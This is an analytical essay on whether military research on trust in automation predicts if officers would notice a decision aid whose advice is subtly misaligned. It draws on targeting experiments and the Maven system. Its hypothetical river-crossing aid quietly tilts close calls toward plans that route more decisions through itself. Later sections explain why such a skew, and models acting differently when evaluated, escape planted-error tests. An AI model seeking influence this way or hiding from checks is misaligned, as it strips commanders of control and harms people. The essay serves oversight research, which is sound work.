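# Does command-and-control trust research predict whether officers would notice subtly misaligned AI advice?

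## What would an officer have to notice, and why might trust research help?

A military decision aid is software that gives an officer a recommendation, ranking or assessment, which the officer is free, on paper, to accept or reject. Some aids mark possible targets in drone video. Others summarise intelligence, predict which units will run short of ammunition, or rank candidate plans, which the military calls courses of action. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how people use decision aids, mostly by giving them one that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it. A few of these experiments have used soldiers, officers or cadets.

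The experiments test whether participants catch clear-cut mistakes, such as an aid labeling a friendly vehicle hostile. AI safety researchers worry about a different problem, which is an aid that gives good advice nearly all the time but steadily biases it, by small amounts, toward goals its users do not share. They call a system with such goals misaligned. Research on trust in automation might help predict whether officers would notice the bias, because it measures how people treat a machine's advice, but it may not apply to errors this subtle.

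### What decision aids do in 2026

In *Beyond Targeting* (2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list six functions of a modern aid. The software takes in all kinds of data, generates information suited to each user's job, lets users build their own displays, automates the steps that follow a decision, shares a single body of knowledge among many people, and connects to the force's existing systems. Advice comes from the second function and varies a good deal with rank. An air defender gets a list of possible airborne threats and the units available to intercept them. A corps-level fires officer, who directs artillery and missiles, gets likely threats in order of priority and a suggested unit to engage each. A combatant commander, who runs all US forces in a region or for a function such as transport, gets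 reports of unusual enemy behaviour, an estimate of the risk and some options for deterring it.

Advice gets harder to check further up that list. The air defender may learn within minutes whether the object was a missile, but the commander may never learn whether the other option would have deterred the enemy better. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* similarly distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human interaction, which lack accurate models and directly observed data.

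The best-documented aid in service is the US military's Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. Maven gathers satellite, drone, radar and signals data onto one map. Computer-vision models mark possible targets with yellow boxes, and human analysts validate the labels. Once a user picks a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, then orders the attack from the same screen. Language models, added more recently, answer questions about documents, look for patterns across thousands of detections and help develop courses of action. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that Maven had generated courses of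 action for strike units in the war with Iran, down to attack vectors and munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

Use of Maven has grown quickly. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon official told a conference that about 50,000 people had access in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Stanley said at the same conference that the system had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, reports that it has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 20 soldiers of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work in 2022 that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. That leaves fewer people in a position to point out when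 something looks odd.

Sources differ on how much protection the remaining human gives. CSIS holds that Maven speeds up targeting without any loss of rigour or judgement, but its figures cover only speed and staffing, not error. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that a person placed in front of a machine provides a false sense of security unless supported by training, doctrine and testing. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 made much the same complaint about human approval.

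### What trust research measures

Automation bias means relying on an automated aid more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe it as a kind of offloading in which people monitor both the system and the task less. For example, a staff officer who used to compare every proposed target with fresh imagery might now sign the list without reading it.

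The bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when a missile crew fires at a friendly aircraft because the system has classified it as an incoming missile. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) uses the US Army's Patriot missile system as its example of this. An omission error is failing to act or look because the aid gave no alert. For example, a watch officer might ignore a fast boat on the radar because no alarm has sounded.

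People also make the opposite error, called algorithm aversion, in which they reject an aid's advice even though following it would give better results. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, the ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

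Trust is an attitude toward the aid, while reliance is the behaviour of following it. A targeting officer may not trust an aid but follow it anyway because there are only four minutes left to decide. Another officer may praise the same aid in every survey but still recheck each line it produces. Questionnaires measure trust, but measuring reliance requires a record of decisions, so a finding about one does not necessarily apply to the other.

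Calibration is the match between how much a person relies on an aid and how accurate the aid is. Heavy reliance can be well calibrated. Kahn gives the example of Navy F/A-18 pilots, whose manual tells them to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the aircraft's attitude more safely than they can. A well-calibrated intelligence analyst might accept an aid's vehicle labels in open desert, where they have been accurate, but check them in a city, where they have not.

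Experimenters measure these things by planting an error, a recommendation they know is wrong, and seeing whether participants follow it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin used this method in a target-identification task to compare West Point cadets with the public. Such results bear on misaligned advice because an officer who never overrules an aid will not block its bad advice, whatever the reason it is bad, and planted errors at least measure the willingness to overrule.

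Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An aid that skewed its advice only on close decisions would look constantly very accurate. If the finding carries over, such an aid would get the least scrutiny.

### An aid that tilts the close calls

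Suppose a corps headquarters has an aid that ranks courses of action. When one plan is clearly better, the aid ranks it first, and the staff have checked this often enough to believe it. Occasionally, when two plans are nearly equal, the aid tends to favor the one that routes more of the later decisions through the aid itself.

Suppose the corps has to get two brigades across a river. Under one plan, each brigade commander has fixed routes, a reserve of ammunition and the authority to improvise. The other plan has the same crossing points and about the same expected losses, but keeps artillery and supplies in a central pool. Headquarters reallocates the pool every few hours on the aid's recommendation. The aid ranks this second plan first. A week later the staff choose between two resupply schedules, and the one that needs constant recalculation scores slightly higher.

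No single recommendation here looks wrong. Plenty of experienced officers would choose to pool artillery unprompted, and an officer who accepts the ranking has made no mistake that an instructor could mark. Any one choice does almost no harm. Over a year, though, the aid comes to shape many more decisions than the command chose to give it, and the staff who used to make those decisions fall out of practice. If the aid's goals also differed from the command's on something more important, the aid would by then have enough influence for that difference to matter.

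Checking the aid's ranking is hard because the aid also supplies the information behind it. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that these systems structure the set of choices before a human considers it, and that their recommendations are difficult to verify independently under time pressure. In the river case, the software that ranks the two plans also produces the loss estimates that make them look nearly equal. To find out whether the choice really was close, an officer would have to redo the estimates another way while the brigades waited.

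The example leaves the cause open, so it helps to distinguish two terms. A skewed aid gives advice that is mostly sound but departs from the user's interest in a consistent direction, whatever the cause. A misaligned aid is a skewed aid whose skew comes from goals of its own that its users do not share. The river aid might be misaligned, or it might equally have learned its skew from training exercises in which centrally run plans happened to score well, without having any goals in the matter. The officer could see identical rankings in either case.

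### Three steps of detection

"Noticing" covers three separate achievements, and officers could manage one without the others.

The officer's first task is to notice that a recommendation is poor. In the river example, this means seeing that the central pool is no better than the alternative, or is a little worse once the command accounts for its brigade commanders' loss of freedom to act.

Then someone has to see that the poor recommendations form a pattern. That requires comparing many decisions and recording, for each one, which option gave the aid more to do later. Staff officers work in shifts and move to new posts, so quite possibly nobody sees enough close calls to compare, and the number needed may be large. The model inside the aid can also change. CSIS reports that in 2026 the Pentagon labelled the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which required vendors to remove Claude,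 the language model that had powered Maven's text tools, from their Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the label in court. Staff who had learned one model's tendencies would have to start again with the next.

Last, the headquarters has to work out what caused the pattern. It could be a software fault, a quirk of the training data, enemy tampering, a planning doctrine built in on purpose, or the aid's own goals. The right response depends heavily on the cause. Retraining on better data might fix a quirk in the data but do nothing about an enemy who still has access to the system.

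Officers need not take these steps in order, or take all of them. An analyst reviewing two years of rankings could find the tilt without having judged any single ranking poor. A major could be bothered by the river plan, overrule it and never think of it again. Some officers will suspect the aid of hidden motives from the first day without evidence, and if it does turn out to be misaligned, they will have been right by luck.

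The question is whether a measured tendency to follow or reject planted errors predicts success at each of the three steps. "Predict" can mean two things here, and either could be true without the other. It can mean that people who reject more planted errors also do better at a given step, which would help a military choose who works with an aid. Or it can mean that an intervention that reduces a group's commission errors, such as a training course, also improves the group's detection of a skew.

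Better-calibrated officers could even be less likely to notice the misalignment. As the experiments define it, a well-calibrated officer relies on an aid in proportion to its accuracy. The river aid is accurate wherever anyone can check it, so such an officer would have reason to accept its ranking.

### Has this happened?

The question is whether officers would find out if their headquarters had such an aid. No public report appears to describe a fielded military aid that was misaligned in this way. That is weak evidence that none has been, because much of what these systems do is classified, and a tilt confined to close calls would go unreported unless someone noticed it.

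The nearest public case is the US strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. A UN mission counted 157 dead. Military records still labelled the site an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps facility, and Maven listed it as a recommended target, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg's sources said that some staff at US Central Command had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike.

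Other accounts blame the software less. In Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), former officials in March blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times story that investigators later found two central failures: others missed an analyst's note, and systems did not exchange data. As of late October the Pentagon had not published its own inquiry, so how to divide the blame is unsettled.

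These accounts describe stale data and, in Bloomberg's version, a commission error of the kind that planted errors imitate. None involves an aid with its own goals. At Minab, someone could also have checked the advice against a ground truth: the building was a school, and an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. The staff choosing between two river crossings have no such fact to look up.

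## What have military experiments found when the advice is wrong?

### Wrong labels and wrong recommendations

The early experiments, run on simple simulated aids long before language models, compared wrong information about a situation with wrong advice about how to respond. In *Status or Recommendation* (1990), William Crocoll and Bruce Coury had people identify aircraft in a simulated air-defence task and decide whether to engage them. One group got the aid's label of friendly, hostile or unknown, another got its recommendation to engage or hold fire, and a third got both. When the aid was right, it helped all three groups about equally. When it was wrong, people who had its recommendation did worse than people who had only its label.

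The usual explanation is that a label leaves the operator more to think through than a recommendation does. Suppose the aid wrongly labels an airliner hostile. An operator who has only the label must still decide whether to shoot, so they look at the aircraft's height, speed and course. They may then see that it is climbing steadily along a civilian air route and doubt the label. An operator whose screen reads "engage" can act without looking at any of that. A label is also easier to check, because it is a single claim that the operator can refute with a good look at the aircraft. A recommendation depends on the label, the danger the aircraft poses and the available weapons, so checking it properly means repeating the whole assessment.

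In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman (2007) tested an automated aid that was right in either 80% or 60% of trials. Eighteen participants did a "sensor-to-shooter" task, in which they picked the most dangerous enemy unit and chose a friendly unit to attack it. In one condition the aid only showed relevant information, such as the distances between units. In three others it also recommended a pairing, by ranking all the options, offering a shortlist or naming a single best choice.

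With the 80% aid, wrong output reduced accuracy more in all three recommending conditions than in the information condition. With the 60% aid, wrong output reduced accuracy in both kinds of condition. Recommendations therefore did more harm than information when the aid was better, presumably because people had less reason to check it. The sample was only 18 people, but the result fits Lyell and Coiera's finding about constantly accurate aids. Rovira and colleagues advised that designers who could not guarantee perfect recommendations should instead give users information or tools for inspecting the raw data. Maven gives both status information, in its yellow boxes, and a recommendation, in its ranked list of aircraft and weapons.

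M. L. Cummings's *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004) draws mainly on accidents and earlier studies to argue that once a computer has produced a solution, people tend not to look for evidence against it, and that time pressure makes this worse. A year earlier, Patriot missile batteries had shot down two friendly aircraft in the Iraq war, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe those accidents as a complicated cascade of human and machine failures, which started with an error in the decision aid and was made worse by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. That practice makes it harder to explain the accidents by psychology alone, since the crews were partly doing what their organisation had taught them to do.

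### Nine thousand people and an aid that was right half the time

Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, run in 2022, used about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten scored rounds in which they had ten or seven seconds to classify an aircraft with some of its features hidden. In most rounds, a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then offered an identification, and participants could keep or change their answer. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing and training.

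The experimenters randomly chose whether the advice was right, so it was right about half the time. That is no better than guessing when the only options are friend and enemy. Participants could not discover this because they got no feedback after practice.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how that rate varied with "AI background", an index of people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. With other factors held constant, the chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. In their account, complete novices are reluctant to rely on the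 algorithm, people with some exposure rely on it too much, and experienced people rely on it to a sensible degree.

People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers over 25% of the time when an AI advised them, compared with 18% for people with a perfect practice score. How well tested the algorithm was said to be made a substantial difference for participants with above-average trust in AI, but those who distrusted AI in general paid little attention to it.

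Calling this a curve of automation bias is questionable because a changed answer counts the same whether the advice was right or wrong. Someone who switches in 25% of rounds might be accepting errors or good corrections. Most participants also had good reason to want help, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, where guessing would give 2.5. Deferring to an extensively tested algorithm is reasonable for someone who is nearly guessing, so "bias" is a harsh name for it.

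Psychologists who study detection distinguish between sensitivity, which is how well a person tells sound advice from unsound, and the criterion, which is how ready the person is to accept advice of any kind. Suppose two radar operators each follow 5% of the wrong advice they get, but one follows 60% of the right advice and the other follows only 5% of it. They have the same rate of commission errors, but only the first can tell good advice from bad, because the second rejects nearly all advice whether it is right or wrong.

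Rates of switching mostly reflect the criterion. An appendix to Horowitz and Kahn's paper comes closer to measuring sensitivity, because it reports how often switching to the AI's answer corrected a mistake among participants who did badly during practice. For those with the least AI background, only about half of switches were corrections, and the rest replaced a right answer with a wrong one. For those with the most, nearly 70% were corrections. That suggests experience with AI helps people choose which advice to take, although the figure also depends on how often their first answers were wrong.

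### West Point cadets against the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They emailed 529 students in a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

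| Easier rounds with AI advice | West Point cadets (2025) | Young public sample (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |

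The first two rows describe the same mistakes with different denominators. The totals of 516 and 1,592 roughly match the number of easier rounds in which an AI gave advice, right or wrong. The advice was right in about half of those rounds, which therefore offered no chance to follow wrong advice. Halving the denominators gives roughly 7.8% for the cadets and 18% for the public. Kahn and colleagues' adjusted figures come from a regression that uses only the wrong-advice rounds and controls for age, sex, AI background, trust in AI and practice score. The controls evidently have very little effect, and the change of denominator accounts for nearly all of the difference.

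The 8.3% figure is more useful to a commander who wants to know how often cadets give way to a wrong aid. It still somewhat understates that rate, because cadets whose first answer was already wrong had nothing to change when the aid agreed with them. The figure is also imprecise, because it is based on 20 errors and its 95% confidence interval runs from 4.4% to 12.1%. The public's interval, 15.0% to 21.3%, does not overlap it, so the cadets very probably did follow wrong advice less often than the public.

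The figures for rejecting correct advice are much less reliable. If about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds carried correct advice, then 229 "rejections" would mean that cadets turned down nearly nine in ten correct recommendations, even though they had got 77% of their practice rounds right. More likely, the count includes every round in which a cadet kept the original answer, even when that answer was right and the AI agreed with it. Kahn and colleagues describe restricting the analysis to advice that contradicted the first answer, but that restriction should have left far fewer than 516 rounds. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the aid from confidence in one's own answer. These numbers give little support to their conclusion that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups, or to their finding that cadets and the public were equally averse.

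The cadets resisted wrong advice better, but the reason is less clear. Kahn and colleagues credit West Point's training in military decisions and in AI, but say they cannot prove it. Better aircraft recognition seems unlikely to explain the gap. The young public sample got only 52% of practice rounds right, which is close to guessing, but the gap remained when the regression controlled for practice score, and practice score did not itself predict who followed wrong advice. AI background and stated trust in AI did not predict this either, so a trust questionnaire may not identify careful operators.

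Another possibility is that cadets were more stubborn in general. Across all conditions, with human and AI advisers and with right and wrong advice, they changed their answers a little over half as often as the public did. They followed wrong AI advice a little under half as often. Much of the gap in errors could therefore come from a general reluctance to change answers, and only a modest part from being better at telling good advice from bad.

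The public survey also ran in 2022, whereas the cadets answered in 2025, after chatbots had become ordinary tools for students. Kahn and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that identifying aircraft needs no knowledge of AI and that the average person still knows little about the technology. This defence is weaker for university-educated people under 25, who have adopted AI quickly. It is hard to say how the delay affects the result, because on Horowitz and Kahn's curve a bit more exposure makes some people follow AI more and others follow it less. The cadets were also 72% male, compared with 43% of the public group, more of them studied science or engineering, and they were all American.

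One difference in behaviour looks like a product of training. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the screen described the adviser as extensively tested, against 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. The public barely reacted to the description (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' behaviour as calibration, because they relied more on an aid with better credentials. That would be a good habit in service, but in the experiment the credentials were unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the cadets were adjusting to a claim about the aid and not to its performance.

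The cadets' attitudes were also mixed. They were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits and less likely to call it sinister. But they were more likely to call it dangerous, and on balance they disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public on balance agreed.

### Australian cadets ignore the labels

An Australian team showed officer cadets wrong AI labels, in a broader study of ethical choices, the year before the study that Kahn and colleagues call the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Each watched twelve video clips of about 20 seconds while playing a gunner who covers a reconnaissance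 team with a remote-controlled weapon. In each clip a stranger appears, carrying a rifle or a camera in one set of clips and a gun or a phone in a second set. The rules allowed participants to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent.

Some clips showed boxes and labels like those object-recognition software produces, and the rest had none. The labels were correct in some clips and wrong in others. If cadets relied on the software, they should have made more wrong decisions with wrong labels than with no labels, and fewer with correct ones.

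Dobos and colleagues found no significant effect of labels in either direction. The object the stranger held mattered far more. In the first set of clips, cadets made the right decision much less often when he held a camera than when he held a rifle. If the statistical model is a standard logit, the estimates for the sharper video imply right decisions about nine times in ten for the rifle and only about three times in ten for the camera. Many cadets therefore shot a man who was holding a camera. A correct label could have prevented that mistake, but apparently it did not.

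Dobos and colleagues expected their result to support either the optimists, who think AI will make soldiers more discriminating, or the pessimists. One of the pessimists' worries is Cummings's idea of moral buffering, that people may follow a machine partly because it lets them share the blame. Neither camp had considered that soldiers might ignore the machine.

There are two reasons not to generalise from this. First, the briefing warned participants that labels could be wrong, which probably made some of them discount every label. Second, 81 people watched twelve clips each, giving fewer than a thousand decisions, which the analysis splits across two sets of clips and two levels of video quality. The estimates are therefore too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. In one of the four models, correct labels improved decisions by 0.44 units with a standard error of 0.39, which is compatible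 with either no effect or quite a useful one.

The result fits Crocoll and Coury's. The labels gave cadets status information about an object in plain view and did not instruct them to shoot. Any cadet who doubted a label could look at the man's hands.

### Israeli personnel and a replica of a real targeting aid

The largest military sample comes from *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026), for which Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They recreated the interface and functions of a targeting aid in actual use. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property).

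*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) gives a fuller account of the comparison behind that claim. It reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the aid. The gap widened when the expected collateral damage was high and disappeared when participants got more detailed information. The team found no evidence of automation bias.

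Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's account mentions a recommendation that the experimenters had deliberately made wrong, or a strike that participants should have refused. Both describe how willing participants were to approve strikes recommended by a human or by a machine. Rejecting advice is algorithm aversion only if the advice was worth following. If the strikes had no right answer, an officer who turned one down because software had proposed it may have been showing excellent judgement. The experiments show that Israeli personnel preferred a human source to a machine when people might die, but not how often they would have caught a bad target.

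The finding of no automation bias needs the same care. It means that officers were no more likely to approve a strike because the aid had proposed it. An officer who approved nearly every strike from both sources would also show no automation bias.

Approval rates were also higher among men, people with conservative views and people who felt vengeful toward the adversary, according to a commenter on Schneier's post who went through the paper's results. These traits are unrelated to the quality of the intelligence, so the approval rate reflects willingness to strike as well as willingness to believe the aid.

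Shereshevsky uses the result against legal and ethical scholars who assume that officers will rubber-stamp whatever a targeting system proposes. The criticism is partly fair, because much of that literature cites no evidence from military decisions, and Shereshevsky acknowledges that this is a single study with clear limitations. But the study included no advice known to be wrong, so it can't settle whether officers would approve wrong advice.

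### Why the results disagree

Much of the dispute over automation bias and algorithm aversion arises because studies make different comparisons. *Black Box Warfare* compares responses to an AI source with responses to a human one. By that standard, the West Point cadets were neither biased nor averse, because they changed their answers about equally often for the AI (6.5% of rounds) and the human analyst (6.1%). Kahn and colleagues' error rates instead compare the cadets' answers with the truth. An officer who approved 70% of bad strikes when an AI aid proposed them and 80% when a colleague did would count as averse to algorithms under the *Black Box Warfare* measure, but as severely prone to automation bias under Kahn and colleagues' measure.

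Participants also differed in how much evidence they could see for themselves. The Australians could watch the man and his camera for 20 seconds, and the software made no difference to them. The people identifying aircraft had a few seconds and a partly hidden silhouette to go on, and in the nine-country survey they changed their answers more often in the harder rounds. The Israelis were judging intelligence about a target, so they could see far less for themselves. If lack of evidence were all that mattered, they should have relied heavily on the aid.

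The stakes probably explain why they held back. In the Israeli task, rejecting the advice meant not carrying out a strike, which is the cautious choice when civilians are nearby. The aircraft task had no cautious choice, because calling a friendly aircraft hostile is as wrong as calling a hostile one friendly, and participants who rejected the advice could only guess. An officer who is reluctant to kill on an AI's advice might therefore still readily accept its other advice, such as a fuel schedule or a recommendation to leave a target alone.

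Reports from the field seem to contradict the laboratory findings. *Black Box Warfare* itself cites reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved suggestions from Lavender, a system that identified suspected militants, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early accounts of decisions made in seconds were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, the speed resulted from policy and is weak evidence of how much any individual trusted the system. More generally, they attribute errors to the organisation when its standing procedures tell staff to trust an aid more than its accuracy warrants. The surveys could not measure this effect, because the cadets answered alone, typically in about 12 minutes, with no superior waiting and no list of targets to get through.

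In the aircraft task, Kahn and colleagues could measure commission errors but not omission errors, because participants who got no advice had no chance to revise their answer.

Together, the studies support fairly modest conclusions. Military participants do not accept everything an aid proposes, and West Point cadets accept less wrong advice than young civilians do. Officers' readiness to accept advice also varies with the situation. It seems to rise when the task is hard, when the aid comes with good credentials and when people have little confidence in their own answer. It falls when they can see for themselves or when accepting the machine's advice means killing someone. How far this readiness is a stable trait of individuals is unknown, because the aircraft and video experiments each used a single kind of task and so could not show whether a cadet who resists bad advice in one job would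 resist it in another.

The corps staff choosing between two river crossings would have a well-tested aid that gives a recommendation instead of a label, and they would have little independent evidence about which plan was better. Expected losses would be about the same under both plans, so accepting the aid's choice would not feel like approving a strike. Based on the evidence so far, they would be more willing to accept the aid's advice than the Israeli personnel were.

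## How do planted errors differ from a consistent skew?

The military experiments measured how people respond to plainly wrong advice, whereas the river aid gives advice that an experienced officer could defend. The West Point aircraft task is useful for comparing the two because Kahn and colleagues describe exactly how they produced the wrong advice and which answers they scored.

| Feature | Planted errors at West Point | Consistent skew in the river aid |
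|---|---|---|
| Frequency | About half of all recommendations | Only some recommendations, all on close calls |
| Direction | None, because chance decides each error | Always toward plans that give the aid more to do |
| Plausibility | Contradicts the aircraft's visible features | A plan that many officers would choose unprompted |
| Checking on the spot | Possible, in the rounds that counted as bias | Requires new loss estimates from another source |
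| Reaction to the situation | None, because the adviser follows a script | Possible |
| Place of the distortion | In the stated answer | In the ranking, the estimates behind it or the plans left out |

### Random errors have no direction

Randomising whether the adviser is right is sound experimental practice. If the adviser had failed mainly on the aircraft that were hardest to recognise, researchers could not have told whether participants were responding to the advice or to the difficulty of the picture. But randomising also removes the pattern that would reveal a skewed aid. An adviser that fails at random calls some friendly aircraft hostile and some hostile aircraft friendly, without leaning either way. A cadet who wrote down every recommendation and later learned every right answer would find only that the adviser was unreliable. The task could therefore test whether people notice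 a poor recommendation, but not whether they see a pattern or work out its cause.

Errors also do more harm in total when they share a direction. Suppose each poor recommendation moves one unit of authority between headquarters and its brigades. A hundred errors in random directions mostly cancel out, leaving a typical net shift of about ten units, while a hundred errors in the same direction produce a shift of a hundred. An officer who judges the river aid one decision at a time sees only one-unit shifts, each too small to be worth disputing.

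The West Point adviser was also wrong far more often than any aid a headquarters would keep. Experimenters plant errors this often because most people taking a ten-round survey would never see one if the adviser failed only once in a hundred rounds.

Some researchers have made the errors more realistic. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), participants steered a ship to avoid a collision with the help of automated advice, which the experimenters programmed to fail more often on harder trials. A trial was harder when the two ships would pass very close to each other if the participant did nothing, because it is then difficult to tell which way to turn. The experimenters thought it highly plausible that real imperfect automation fails like this. The errors therefore fall mostly on close calls, as the river aid's would. But one turn still leaves more room than the other, so every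 error can be compared with a right answer.

### Errors that participants could see

Kahn and colleagues had good reason to count automation bias only in the easier rounds. In the harder ones, one of the three identifying features was completely hidden, so a participant who followed wrong advice might just have been making a reasonable guess. But this excludes the rounds that most resemble a choice between two nearly equal plans, and scores only those where a skewed aid would have the least influence on decisions.

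Experimenters can mark an answer as a mistake only if they know the right answer, so a planted error has to be wrong by a standard everyone accepts. There is no such standard for choosing between the two river plans.

Planted errors are plausible at first sight. "Hostile" is as believable a label as "friendly" until someone looks at the wings. Kahn and colleagues note that current AI errors are often plausible but false outputs, and their task imitates that. But careful checking exposes a false label, while the river plan still looks reasonable after the same scrutiny.

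The West Point adviser also followed a script. Its errors did not depend on who was reading, how much time they had or whether they had caught the last one. A fielded aid's errors could depend on all of these, even if the aid had no goals of its own. Suppose the vendor retrains the river aid every few months on records of which recommendations the staff accepted. Retraining would make the clumsy recommendations that staff reject rarer and the subtly tilted ones they accept more common. After a few cycles, most of the remaining errors would be ones that this headquarters does not catch. Evidence from 2026 also indicates that some AI models can recognise when someone is evaluating them, which might lead them to behave differently in a test than in service. Scripted aids do not reproduce this.

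### Sensitivity and readiness to accept

Signal detection theory puts numbers on sensitivity and on the criterion, or readiness to accept advice. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied the theory to people who have to pick out an AI system's inaccurate or unfair outputs. The standard formulas are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

H is the share of sound advice that a person accepts, and F is the share of unsound advice they accept. The function z converts a percentage into standard deviations from the middle of the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes about 1.28 and 20% becomes about −0.84. Sensitivity, d′, is zero for someone who accepts sound and unsound advice equally often. The criterion, c, is negative for people who lean toward accepting advice and positive for those who lean toward rejecting it.

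An officer who accepts 90% of sound advice and 20% of blatant errors has a d′ of 1.28 + 0.84, or about 2.1, and a c of about −0.2. In the theory, each recommendation has some degree of apparent rightness, and the officer accepts anything above a cut-off. Sound recommendations vary around one point on that scale, and blatant errors vary around a point 2.1 standard deviations lower. This officer's cut-off lies between the two points, so they accept most of the sound advice and reject most of the errors.

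If the blatant errors are replaced with skewed advice that looks almost as good as sound advice, so that d′ is only 0.2, the officer has no reason to move the cut-off, because sound advice looks the same as before. H therefore stays at 90%, z(F) becomes 1.28 − 0.2 = 1.08, and F is about 86%. The officer who rejected four in five blatant errors now rejects about one in seven skewed recommendations, and still rejects one in ten sound ones.

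In this calculation, "the same readiness to accept" means the same cut-off, not the same c. The formula measures c from the midpoint between sound and unsound advice, and that midpoint moves when the unsound advice gets more convincing. If c stayed at −0.2, the officer would accept about 55% of skewed advice and only 63% of sound advice. That would require the officer to become much more suspicious of all advice just as the errors became harder to see. A fixed cut-off is the more realistic assumption for someone who does not know about the skew.

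An officer could try to compensate for poor sensitivity by being stricter. The same formulas give the likely results:

| Sound advice accepted | Blatant errors accepted (d′ = 2.1) | Moderate errors accepted (d′ = 1) | Skewed advice accepted (d′ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 61% | 86% |
| 60% | 3% | 23% | 52% |
| 26% | Under 1% | 5% | 20% |

Suppose a training course leads officers to accept 60% of sound advice instead of 90%. Their acceptance of blatant errors falls from 20% to 3%, so an experiment that counted only commission errors would make the course look very successful. With the skewed aid, the same officers refuse about half of the skewed recommendations and 40% of the sound ones, and can still barely tell the two apart. They have blocked part of the skew without noticing it. To get acceptance of skewed advice down to 20%, they would have to reject nearly three-quarters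 of the sound advice, which would leave the headquarters little reason to keep using the aid.

Real users probably perform worse than the officer in this example. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets of people making decisions with AI advice, on subjects including skin cancer, deepfake videos and the chance that an offender would be rearrested. It measured or estimated how often people adopted the AI's answer when it contradicted their own judgement. They did so in 34% of cases when the AI was right and in 20% when it was wrong. Those rates imply a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, meaning that people mostly kept their own answer and were only modestly more likely to switch when the AI was right. The errors were on questions with a known right answer, such as the result of a biopsy.

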